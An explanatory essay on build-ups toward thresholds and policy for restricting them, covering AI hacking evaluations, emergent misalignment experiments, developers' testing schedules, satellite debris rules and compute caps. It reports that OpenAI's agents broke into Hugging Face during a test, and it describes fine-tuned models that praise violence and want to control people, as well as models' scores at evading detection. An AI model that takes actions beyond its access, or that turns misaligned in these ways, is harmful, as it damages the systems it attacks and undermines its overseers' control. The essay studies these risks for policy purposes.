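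Repeated attempts are also cheap. AISI puts the cost of one full-length run with Opus 4.6 at about $85, so 100 attempts would cost about $8,500. A criminal who attacked many poorly defended companies would need only a few successes, and might profit even from an incomplete attack. The threshold at which a model becomes useful to such a criminal may therefore be well below a 50% completion rate.

### From High to Critical

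OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for sorting models by risk, has two levels for hacking ability. A model is at the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It is at the Critical level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

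In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High for the first time. This was a precaution, as OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had reached that level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to reach Critical. OpenAI released Astra two days later with restrictions on its most advanced hacking abilities, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026).

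Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra again did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. It also broke through the protections of a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system in assessments led by human experts.

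Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, made its own comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* and found fairly small differences on short, separate challenges. Average success rose from 94 to 100 per cent in simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 per cent in finding and exploiting flaws, but hardly changed in evading detection, at 52 per cent compared with 51. Yet Astra solved a scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before. Modest gains on single tasks can have this effect when a longer task combines many of them. Evasion still seems to be a limit, since an attack that depends on staying hidden will often be detected even if the model does everything else perfectly.

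Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding, unless the two groups tested different systems or meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI had reasons to be cautious after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and may have applied the definition more readily than an outsider would.

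Astra's move from High to Critical in seven months is weak evidence of how abruptly its abilities grew. The High label was precautionary, and because there is no level between the two, even steady progress would appear as a single jump.

### Can anyone undo the crossing?

Nothing in the 32-step calculation keeps a capability in place once it exists. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so they lose access to its capabilities if the developer withdraws it. The calculation therefore does not describe a tipping point by the test that separates a lake that stays turbid from one whose change is reversible.

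Capabilities are harder to contain once a model's weights are public, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026, little more than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it also completed the 32-step attack, in one of ten attempts. Moonshot AI had said it would publish the weights by 27 July. On its wider set of tests, AISI found that leading open models had recently trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Companies can still raise the threshold by fixing their software, which makes the capability less dangerous, but they have only a few months to do it.

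AI that speeds up AI research is a stronger candidate for a tipping point, because each improvement would help produce the next. Anthropic sets its threshold for this at the point where AI doubles the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. The company says Opus 5 does not cross this threshold and is not close to replacing its researchers. Even a doubling might not lead to runaway progress, since each improvement could be harder to find than the last.

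### Bad data and bad behaviour

A model's behaviour may also have thresholds. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues briefly trained language models further on computer code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example by praising violence or saying they wished to control people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on answers in one subject at a time, such as health or car maintenance, and varied the share that were deliberately wrong. They then asked the models unrelated questions. They found no general misbehaviour when the share was small, but it appeared once the share reached somewhere between 25 and 75 per cent, depending on the subject. Below that share, a developer who looked only at the model's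 behaviour would have thought the bad data harmless.

The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder to break the models' internal activity down into many features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. One feature responded most strongly to the words of morally dubious characters. It was already more active when only 5 per cent of the training answers were wrong, in cases where the behavioural tests still found no misbehaviour. In a training set of 6,000 examples, that would provide a warning at 300 wrong answers, compared with at least 1,500 before any visible change in behaviour.

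The warning is less impressive than this comparison suggests, though. Wang and colleagues picked out the feature by comparing the original model with models they already knew to be misaligned. A developer watching for an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour would not know which features to watch. The behavioural tests may also have been too coarse, since a model that misbehaves once in ten thousand answers will usually score zero on a few hundred questions. So the internal measure may have detected a change in behaviour that had already begun.

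These experiments also differ from a build-up over time, because each model learned from one fixed mixture rather than from bad data added month after month. A few hundred correct examples restored normal behaviour, so the models did not show the hysteresis of a lake that stays turbid after a large cut in fertiliser. A developer would still have to notice the problem before supplying the examples.

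### When small improvements call for new tests

A developer that fully tested every model would never miss a threshold by waiting too long to test, but a full test takes weeks of expert work. Developers therefore need a rule for when small changes have added up enough to justify another full test.

The starting point for a comparison matters as much as the size of the change. Suppose a company repeats its full tests only after a fourfold improvement, and each new model is 30 per cent better than the last. If staff compare each model with the one before it, they will never repeat the tests, even though ten such steps amount to nearly a fourteenfold improvement. If they compare it with the last fully tested model, they will repeat the tests at the sixth step.

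Anthropic's policy used to work in the second way. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) and its recent predecessors required a new assessment when effective compute had grown fourfold since the last full assessment, or after six months' worth of improvements to how people trained and used the model. Effective compute counts better methods as extra computation. At Epoch's rate, training compute alone takes about ten months to grow fourfold. If better methods also tripled the effect of each FLOP every year, effective compute would grow fourfold in about six months.

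The original 2023 policy required new tests every three months. It also called for a safety buffer, so that a model that passed should stay below the danger level even after a sixfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions, and judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Relaxing a limit after missing it resembles the pattern Diane Vaughan described at NASA, although Anthropic published its reasons, and better tests may well be worth a longer wait.

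Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, says that the company now commits to publishing a Risk Report on all its current models every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a document with each new model explaining how that model changes the assessment, and it says it generally tests several versions of a model during training as well. The newest version of the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has been in force since 8 July. Because the reports follow a calendar, many small changes cannot postpone the next one. But in less than six months, the longest interval allowed, models went from never finishing AISI's simulated attack to finishing it 8 times out of 10, so the checks between reports matter a great deal.

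Google DeepMind began with a numerical rule too. Under its 2024 Frontier Safety Framework, it aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of smaller improvements. The 2025 revisions instead rely on alert thresholds, which are test scores set low enough that a model should trigger an alert before it could become dangerous, even if it keeps improving until the next tests. If progress speeds up, the company can lower the alert score or test more often. This approach comes closest to managing a safety margin, but it requires forecasting how much a model could improve between tests, which Anthropic said it could not do with confidence.

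OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. At Epoch's rate, growth in training compute alone would trigger tests about every five months. The April 2025 version dropped this threshold. It covers every new frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and agents used only within the company if they substantially advance what AI can do. Smaller updates require new tests if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. The rule therefore applies only once someone notices the gain, and one large improvement is easier to notice than several small ones.

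A rule based on releases can also miss changes to an existing model, and AISI remarks that notable jumps do not always require a new release. The second version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested was a later stage of the same model, yet it completed an industrial simulation that the first had failed to complete. Users can also get further with an unchanged model by letting it work for longer. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens.

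## The argument for restricting each contribution

Testing on a schedule and watching for warnings both allow contributions to continue until something looks wrong. The alternative is to restrict contributions from the start, including those that nobody can show to be harmful. A restriction can be a ban, a cap, a fee or a permit. The argument for it has six premises:

1. There is a threshold ahead, and crossing it would cause a catastrophic loss.
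2. The contributions all add to one stock.
3. Nobody will detect the approach of the threshold in time.
4. Enough contributors will obey the restriction.
5. There is no cheaper place to act, such as widening the drain, raising the threshold, blocking triggers or limiting the damage.
6. The benefits that people give up are smaller than the loss they avoid.

The first two premises describe the danger and the other four concern the remedy, so a restriction can be a mistake even when the danger is real.

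### One threshold and one stock

A threshold doesn't have to be certain to justify action, but its proponents should be able to describe how the failure would happen, as ecologists can for a lake with phosphorus in its mud. The expected loss then depends on how likely they are to be right. If imagining a catastrophe were enough, the argument would support restricting nearly everything, and it would also count against the restrictions, since people can imagine those ending in catastrophe too.

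The second premise can fail because contributions of the same kind add very different amounts to the stock. A dead satellite 400 km up usually falls out of orbit within a few years because thin air slows it, but one at 1,200 km can stay up for more than a thousand years. A limit on the number of satellites would treat the two alike, and might encourage operators to choose the higher orbit, where they need fewer satellites to cover the Earth. A regulator can avoid this by basing the limit on how much each contribution adds and how long it lasts. If nobody can estimate that, a general restriction may mainly restrict contributions that don't matter.

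### How good a warning would have to be

Suppose a billion uses of some technology remain, and one of them will cause a loss of $10 billion. Each use is equally likely to be the one that causes it. By the L/N calculation, each use costs $10 in expectation. If a use is worth $1, preventing it saves $9 on average.

A warning system reduces that saving. Let w be the share of the expected loss that warning and response together avert. Each use then costs 10(1 − w) dollars, so restriction pays only if 10(1 − w) is greater than 1, which means that w is below 90 per cent. In general, if a use is worth b, restriction pays when

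w < 1 − bN/L.

| Value of one use | Share of the loss that warnings must avert to make restriction unnecessary |
|---|---|
| $0.10 | 99% |
| $1 | 90% |
| $5 | 50% |
| $10 or more | none |

Ninety per cent is a demanding standard because somebody must detect the danger, people must respond in time, and the response must work. If each of these steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time, w is only about 86 per cent. Even when set at 2 points, the debt alarm for banking crises missed 9 per cent of them, so regulators would have had to prevent 99 per cent of the damage from every crisis it caught for w to reach 90 per cent.

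A warning system has to avert much less of the loss if the threshold may not exist. If there is only a one in ten chance that the threshold lies among the billion uses, each use has an expected cost of $1 at the start, and restriction just breaks even when there is no warning system. But if the threshold certainly exists, each remaining use has an expected cost of $20 after 500 million safe ones, and a warning system has to avert 95 per cent of the loss.

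The value of a use is often as hard to estimate as the threshold. Other people may gain from it as well as the user, and if the use also reduces some other danger, that reduction is part of its value. Supporters of a technology tend to cite its total value. For example, *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of launch costs, cites an estimate of more than $600 billion for the space economy in 2024.

 

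A restriction rarely removes all of that, though. It mostly removes the least valuable uses, so their value is what belongs in the calculation.

Warnings and restrictions can also make each other more effective. Suppose an alarm sounds when 10 million uses remain before the threshold, and people make a million uses a day. They have ten days to respond, or twenty if a restriction has already halved the rate of use. A warning that narrows down where the threshold lies can also make people more willing to obey a restriction.

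### Will people obey?

Researchers have studied this with games in which a group can lose money unless its members together contribute enough. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund held less than €120 at the end, the players risked losing whatever they had kept. The risk was 90 per cent for ten groups, 50 per cent for another ten and 10 per cent for the last ten.

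Five groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, one did at 50 per cent, and none did at 10 per cent. A player who paid a fair share of the target gave €20 and had €20 left. A player who paid nothing in a group that failed would keep, on average, €4 at 90 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. Cooperation therefore brought a clear gain only at the highest risk, and half the groups still failed there. Nearly all groups failed at the two lower risks.

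Those players knew the target exactly. In 2012 Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg reported that groups still cooperated when they were unsure how large the loss would be, but that cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold was. They then varied the uncertainty about the threshold in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), an experiment with 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, players announced how many chips they intended to buy, but these announcements were not binding.

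| Where the threshold lay | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 150 chips | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 condition had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. In the three conditions with more uncertainty, only one group had any chance, and its chance was 7 per cent.

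Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a sharp break between the second and third conditions. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of R chips, and everyone else buys their share of the chips needed to reach the top of the range, a player who buys one expensive chip fewer saves €1, loses the €0.05 it would have earned, and raises the chance of losing €15 by 1/R. Buying one fewer is therefore profitable unless 15/R is at least 0.95, so the range must be no wider than 15.8 chips to deter it. The range from 145 to 155 is narrow enough, but 140 to 160 is too wide.

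This is the L/N calculation with one player's loss in place of the whole group's. When the range is 100 chips, an expensive chip reduces the group's expected loss by €1.50 and earns the group another €0.50, so it is worth twice its €1 price. The buyer gets only a tenth of that, or €0.20. A fine of €0.80 for each missing chip would make up the difference between the buyer's gain and the price. Barrett and Dannenberg likewise conclude that agreements need enforcement when uncertainty is large, citing the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as an example.

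In practice, better information would arrive after people had already begun to contribute. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) studied this situation in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, with 240 people playing a version of the six-player game in dollars. Some groups knew from the start that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of these groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

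With a threshold of $120, 90 per cent of the groups that knew it from the start would have avoided the loss, compared with 30 per cent of those that never got a warning. The figure was only 40 per cent with the wide warning and 70 per cent with the narrow one. Each condition had just ten groups, so even the difference between 30 and 70 per cent could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups with the narrow warning contributed the $132 that would have made them completely safe, although this was just $22 per player.

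These games probably understate the problem in one respect. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) points out that they treat uncertainty as a known set of odds, which nobody has for a real river or ocean current. It also cites earlier experiments in which people who were less sure of the size of a shared resource tended to overestimate it and take too much. But the players could not pass laws, inspect one another or impose fines, so the results are better evidence about voluntary restraint than about obedience to a law. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected, although communication did not change how committed free riders behaved.

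How many contributors must comply depends on how fast the stock drains. Suppose contributions total 100 units a year, and a restriction halves those of 60 per cent of contributors, cutting the total to 70. If nothing drains from the stock, it takes 43 per cent longer to reach the threshold but still reaches it. If 75 units drain each year, the stock starts to shrink. The restriction neither delays the threshold nor shrinks the stock if the remaining contributors take over the business that the others have given up.

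### Acting somewhere else

Restriction may also be unnecessary if somebody can cheaply undo a contribution. Suppose a use adds $10 of expected loss and removing what it adds to the stock costs $4. Banning a use worth $6 would then waste $2. Allowing the use and charging $4 for the removal would be better, because the charge would discourage only uses worth less than $4.

Relying on removal works only if the removal happens, and it often costs far more than prevention. Not applying phosphorus is much easier than getting it out of a lake bed. Raising the threshold can achieve little, as with using a tougher metal for a cracked part, or can make the eventual failure worse, as embankments did on the Kosi. Blocking one trigger gains time, but if the stock keeps growing, another ordinary event can set off the collapse.

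Limiting the damage is a more plausible alternative to restriction. Evacuation plans, spare equipment and emergency funds work even if nobody knows where the threshold is or can persuade thousands of contributors to cooperate. They are a poor substitute when the loss is permanent, or when it affects everyone at once and leaves nobody unaffected to help.

### Satellites as a test case

In 1978 the NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais warned that satellite collisions could create a belt of debris around the Earth. Each collision produces fragments, and these can cause further collisions. The number of pairs that could collide grows with the square of the number of objects, whereas drag from the thin upper air removes a roughly constant share of them. With invented numbers for one year:

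| Objects in orbit | Removed by drag | Added by collisions | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 | −50 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 30,000 | 300 | 450 | +150 |

Above 20,000 objects, the debris in this example grows even if nobody launches anything.

Kessler and Cour-Palais thought the belt could begin to form before 2000. In 1996 a fragment of an Ariane rocket hit the French satellite Cerise, and in 2009 two whole satellites, Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251, destroyed each other. In its latest annual report, ESA (2026), the European Space Agency expects collisions among objects already in low Earth orbit to increase the debris there even without further launches. If so, part of low orbit already matches the table's last row, and restricting launches can slow the growth of debris but can't stop it.

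ESA also projects that, if current trends continue, an index of risk in low orbit will be four times the agency's target level after 200 years. The target is based on launch traffic before large constellations and assumes good compliance with debris guidelines. It reflects the level of risk that experts used to consider acceptable, so exceeding it does not mean that a cascade has begun.

The main reason to doubt the first premise here is that the catastrophe would be slow. ESA describes a possible cascade over the next centuries. Operators would see collisions become more frequent and could move to lower orbits, where drag clears debris sooner. But noticing this would not let them remove the debris at altitudes where fragments stay for centuries, and by then the cheapest time to prevent it would have passed.

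The satellites still in orbit are also only part of the problem. By May 2025, according to ESA's *Space Environment Statistics* (2025), rockets had put about 21,620 satellites into orbit, of which 14,240 were still there and 11,600 still worked. BGR's *Earth's Space Junk Problem Got Even Worse In 2024, ESA Reports* reports more than 1.2 million objects larger than 1 cm. Most debris so far has come from explosions and other break-ups, and less from collisions. Over the past two decades, accidental break-ups averaged 9.8 a year, but only 1.5 a year left long-lasting fragments, and ESA attributes some of these to designs with known faults. Correcting those designs would be less of a burden than restricting every launch.

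### Five years to leave orbit

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American commercial satellites, limits how long a satellite may stay in orbit after it stops working. The agency replaced a 25-year guideline with a five-year limit (SatNews, 2022). The notice that put the rule into effect (FCC, 2024) applies it to satellites that end their missions in or pass through the region below 2,000 km and then fall back through the atmosphere uncontrolled.

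The benefit depends on how many satellites actually leave. Suppose 1,000 satellites retire each year, those that leave successfully take as long as the rule allows, and those that fail stay for 200 years. The number of dead satellites in orbit eventually settles at these levels:

| Rule | 90% leave successfully | 99% leave successfully |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 42,500 | 26,750 |
| 5 years | 24,500 | 6,950 |

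If 90 per cent of disposals succeed under the five-year rule, most of the dead satellites in orbit are ones that failed to leave. ESA similarly concludes that the usual 90 per cent target will not reduce debris and that the success rate must rise to nearly 100 per cent. Among satellites in low orbit that had to manoeuvre to meet a five-year limit, the share that did so ranged from only 5 to 65 per cent over the past decade. Constellations improve the overall figures because many of their satellites fly low enough for drag to remove them anyway.

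Before the FCC made the rule, NASA's debris office had estimated that shortening the limit from 25 years to five would reduce debris by only about another 10 per cent over 200 years. Leaders of the House science committee questioned whether the FCC had the authority to make the rule. SpaceNews reported that NASA was still leading a review of whether the government's own 25-year standard should change. The rule also does not bind foreign operators who don't serve the American market. These are good reasons to expect a modest benefit, but they would count against the rule only if compliance were expensive.

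Faster disposal also moves some of the risk to the ground. About 1,200 intact objects re-entered the atmosphere in 2025. ESA considers the danger to any one person extremely low, but expects total casualties to grow in the long run unless operators adopt safer designs.

### A fee for using orbit

Akhil Rao, Matthew Burgess and Daniel Kaffine (2020) proposed charging operators an annual fee for each satellite in orbit. Their model combined the physics of debris with the economics of launching. In their model, the best fee rose by 14 per cent a year and reached about $235,000 per satellite in 2040. By then the fee raised the long-run value of the satellite industry from about $600 billion to about $3 trillion, because operators lost fewer satellites to collisions and launched fewer low-value ones.

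At that rate, leaving a dead satellite in orbit for five years would cost its owner nearly $1.2 million. Removing it after one year would save the owner nearly $1 million in fees, whereas the five-year rule gives the owner no reason to remove it early. Rao and colleagues also found that removing debris without charging a fee could make congestion worse, because cleaner orbits attract more launches. This supports the fifth premise, since faster removal may not help if contributions grow to match it.

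The countries that launch satellites would need to agree on the fee, or operators could register wherever it was lowest. The model also treats the industry as many competing users, but a company with thousands of satellites bears much of the collision risk it creates, so it already has a reason to be careful. *Oligopoly competition between satellite constellations will reduce economic welfare from orbit use* models two such companies and finds that constellations run in the public interest could increase the yearly economic benefit by up to 12 per cent. This doesn't refute the larger estimate of a fourfold gain, because the two models measure different things, but that estimate isn't a reliable forecast for an industry dominated by a few constellations.

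### Caps, fees, permits and exemptions

Whether a cap or a fee is better depends on how well the regulator knows the threshold. If the threshold is known to be 600 million uses, a cap of 590 million is safer than a fee, which could let the total pass the threshold if the regulator slightly underestimated demand. But if the threshold could be anywhere up to a billion uses, no particular total justifies a hard stop. A fee of $10, the expected harm of each use, then lets people go ahead with any use worth more than that, whereas a cap could block uses worth $50 in a busy year and allow uses worth $1 in a quiet one. This applies an argument that the economist Martin Weitzman made in 1974 about prices and quantities.

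A warning system that averts 70 per cent of the expected loss should lower the fee from $10 to $3. Governments should raise the fee as the margin shrinks, but may find this hard after years in which nothing has gone wrong. A cap needs fewer adjustments, but somebody has to decide who gets the allowances. Letting holders sell their allowances helps move them to the most valuable uses.

Case-by-case permits let officials distinguish a satellite at 400 km from one at 1,200 km. But they are slow and expensive, and an official who asks whether one application would cause a catastrophe will almost always conclude that it would not. In July 2026 the FCC largely replaced its individual reviews with fixed criteria. It presumes that an application meeting them is in the public interest, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adopts Landscape-Shifting Space Licensing Overhaul*. The FCC said in a statement that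 the industry needs rules that work for hundreds of thousands of satellites.

Fixed criteria are quicker and more predictable, but a limit that is strict for one satellite can be loose for all of them together. ESA's standard requires each spacecraft to have less than a one in 1,000 chance of colliding with an object larger than 1 cm between the end of its mission and re-entry. If 100 satellites a year retired just within that limit, there would be about one collision every ten years. With 10,000 a year, there would be about ten collisions every year, even though every satellite complied.

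Exempting small uses makes sense when reviewing one costs more than the harm it is likely to do, such as a $50 review of a use with an expected harm of $10. But if small uses make up most of the total, exempting them defeats the restriction, and companies may split large projects into small ones to qualify. Mondaq's *Ground Control To Major Reform* (2026) reports that the July overhaul eliminated the FCC's simpler process for small satellites, which was limited to ten per licence. An exemption is safer if it ends automatically once the exempt uses reach a set total. A government can also avoid needing an exemption by charging a few suppliers, for example by taxing fertiliser at the factory instead of licensing every farmer.

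### Cumulative impact in American law

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Regulations issued in 1978 required agencies to consider each project's effects together with those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions. The regulations defined cumulative impacts to include those of "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time".

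This required agencies to study a build-up but not to stop it, since an agency may approve a harmful project after describing the harm. Agencies could also make almost any project look negligible by comparing it with a large enough total. Suppose a threshold lies at 100 units and the stock has reached 99. A project that adds 0.01 units increases the stock by about 0.01 per cent but uses 1 per cent of the amount left before the threshold.

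Critics had a strong case that the reviews took too long. Full impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, and opponents could then challenge them in court. The delays affected solar farms and power lines as well as mines. A review that delays a power line carrying clean energy may add to the pollution the law was meant to reduce.

The first Trump administration removed the definition of cumulative impact from the regulations in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In February 2025 the White House office responsible for the regulations announced that it was withdrawing them, including that definition. In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway for carrying oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had faulted the railway regulator for not studying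 the additional drilling and refining the line might bring. The Supreme Court held that the regulator did not have to study the effects of those separate projects, and that courts should generally defer to agencies about how far a review must extend.

The decision is reasonable for a railway regulator, which has no power over oil wells or refineries. It also doesn't prevent agencies from studying cumulative effects if they choose to. But if every agency looks only at its own projects, another body has to be responsible for the total, and many build-ups have no such body.

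For decades the FCC excused most satellite licences from NEPA review, reasoning that they normally had no significant effect, individually or cumulatively. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office recommended that the FCC re-examine whether this still made sense for large constellations. On 30 September 2026 the commission instead voted to exempt space activities from certain federal environmental rules (Jewett, 2026, *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum*). SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026) describes the change as an exemption for satellite licensing. Operators still have to meet the FCC's debris standards, but the FCC applies them to one licence at a time.

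## Restricting AI compute and AI uses

AI laws that mention compute are limited in a similar way to the FCC's debris standards. They give extra duties to the developer of any single model above a certain size, but don't limit the total compute used for AI. Since July 2026, some of the people who build the largest models have asked governments for ways to slow the build-up.

### What the thresholds count

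The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train one, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious, large-scale harm. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The Commission can impose the same duties on the developer of a model below the threshold.

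The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which compute counts toward a model's total. The total includes the first large training run, later fine-tuning (further training for particular purposes), and the generation of private training data, even data that the developer throws away. Tests and failed experiments don't count. If a small model learns by imitating a larger one, the compute that trained the larger one doesn't count either. This leaves a gap, because a small model can acquire some of a larger one's abilities with little compute of its own.

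California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the count includes compute used for fine-tuning and other material changes after the original training run. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is at 50 times the European threshold and five times the Californian one.

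### A model changed in small steps

Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold. The model then goes through three rounds of further training, each using 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The result depends on who does the training:

| Stage | Total so far (10²⁴ FLOP) | The same company makes every change | A different company makes each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9 | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
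| First change | 11 | Above it, so the extra duties begin | Uses 22% of the original compute |
| Second change | 13 | Duties continue | Uses 22% |
| Third change | 15 | Duties continue | Uses 22% |

The guidelines treat everything a developer does to its own model after the first large run as part of the same model, so its small steps are counted together. A company that changes another company's model normally has legal duties for it only if the change uses more than one third of the original compute. Each of the three companies in the last column uses less than one third, although together they use two thirds.

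It is unclear whether the one-third test adds up changes by different companies. Section 3.2 of the guidelines, which sets the test, does not mention a series of modifications. Other parts of the guidelines count the compute behind any weights that a model inherits, which would put the final model above the threshold, at 15 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But if no single change makes a company responsible, perhaps nobody has to report the total. The Commission could still intervene, because the one-third test is only an indication and a smaller change can make a company responsible if it makes a significant difference to the model.

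### Duties for single models

Neither law forbids anyone to train a model above its threshold. According to a bill analysis by the California Legislature, SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. European penalties are heavier. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but only after the model exists.

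A threshold for single models also doesn't limit the total compute used across many models. A hundred companies could each train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP without crossing either threshold, and together they would use almost twice as much compute as was used to train Grok 4. Setting the threshold per model is reasonable if the danger lies in what the most capable model can do, because a hundred mediocre hackers may not be able to do what one excellent hacker can. It is less reasonable if the danger is a gradual loss of society's resilience, as in the accumulative hypothesis, because widely used smaller models could do much of the damage.

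The California Legislature recognised part of this problem in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

### A cap on compute

An international compute cap would forbid training runs above a set size in every country that joined. Published proposals range from about 10²⁴ FLOP, far below what leading models use, to about 10²⁷, twice the largest run Epoch AI lists.

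A cap on compute is easier to check than a limit on capability because inspectors can count chips. The compute in a run equals the number of chips, times the seconds they run, times their peak speed, times the share of that speed they achieve. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and achieves 40 per cent of it. The centre would take 289 days to reach a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, so inspectors would have months to notice an illegal run. It would reach a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in only about seven hours. A company could then break the cap overnight and use the chips to serve customers for the rest of the year, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing at all times.

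The main technical objection is that compute is a poor and worsening proxy for capability. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy in its guidelines. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, Anthropic wants regulators to eventually switch to capability thresholds, because dangerous models will probably need less compute over time.

Suppose leading models are at the cap, and a dangerous ability requires ten times as much effective compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods triple the effect of each FLOP every year, an uncapped developer reaches the ability in about ten months. With training compute frozen, better methods alone take about 25 months, so the cap delays the ability by about 15 months. To keep the ability out of reach permanently, governments would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year.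 A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would fall to 10²⁴ in just over six years, and would by then restrict many organisations that nobody now considers dangerous.

A fifteen-month delay could help a great deal if people used it well, and it might last longer because researchers also need compute to find better methods. Another advantage of compute over capability is that a developer knows roughly how much compute a run will use before starting it. Regulators could use compute to decide in advance which runs need scrutiny, and capability tests to decide what to allow next.

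### Companies instead of models

In 2025 Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that rules should apply to companies that spend heavily on AI research, whatever the size of each model. Much of the risk depends on how a company works, including how well it contains models during tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a rule that applied only from a model's release would have come too late. A rule for companies also makes it pointless to divide one large project among several models.

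Such a rule comes closer to covering what builds up, because chips and know-how belong to the company and outlast any one model. But it could miss a small company that modifies a powerful open-weight model, and it would not limit the industry's total either. The two approaches can be combined, as in SB 53, which reserves its strictest duties for developers with both a model above the threshold and more than $500 million in annual revenue.

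### Developers ask for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a pause.

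The signatories turned to the government because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. In early September, however, the legislators who led the writing of three state AI laws issued an online statement calling on the companies to coordinate among themselves (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Anthropic's chief executive then made a more detailed case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He also fears that agents as badly behaved as those at Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

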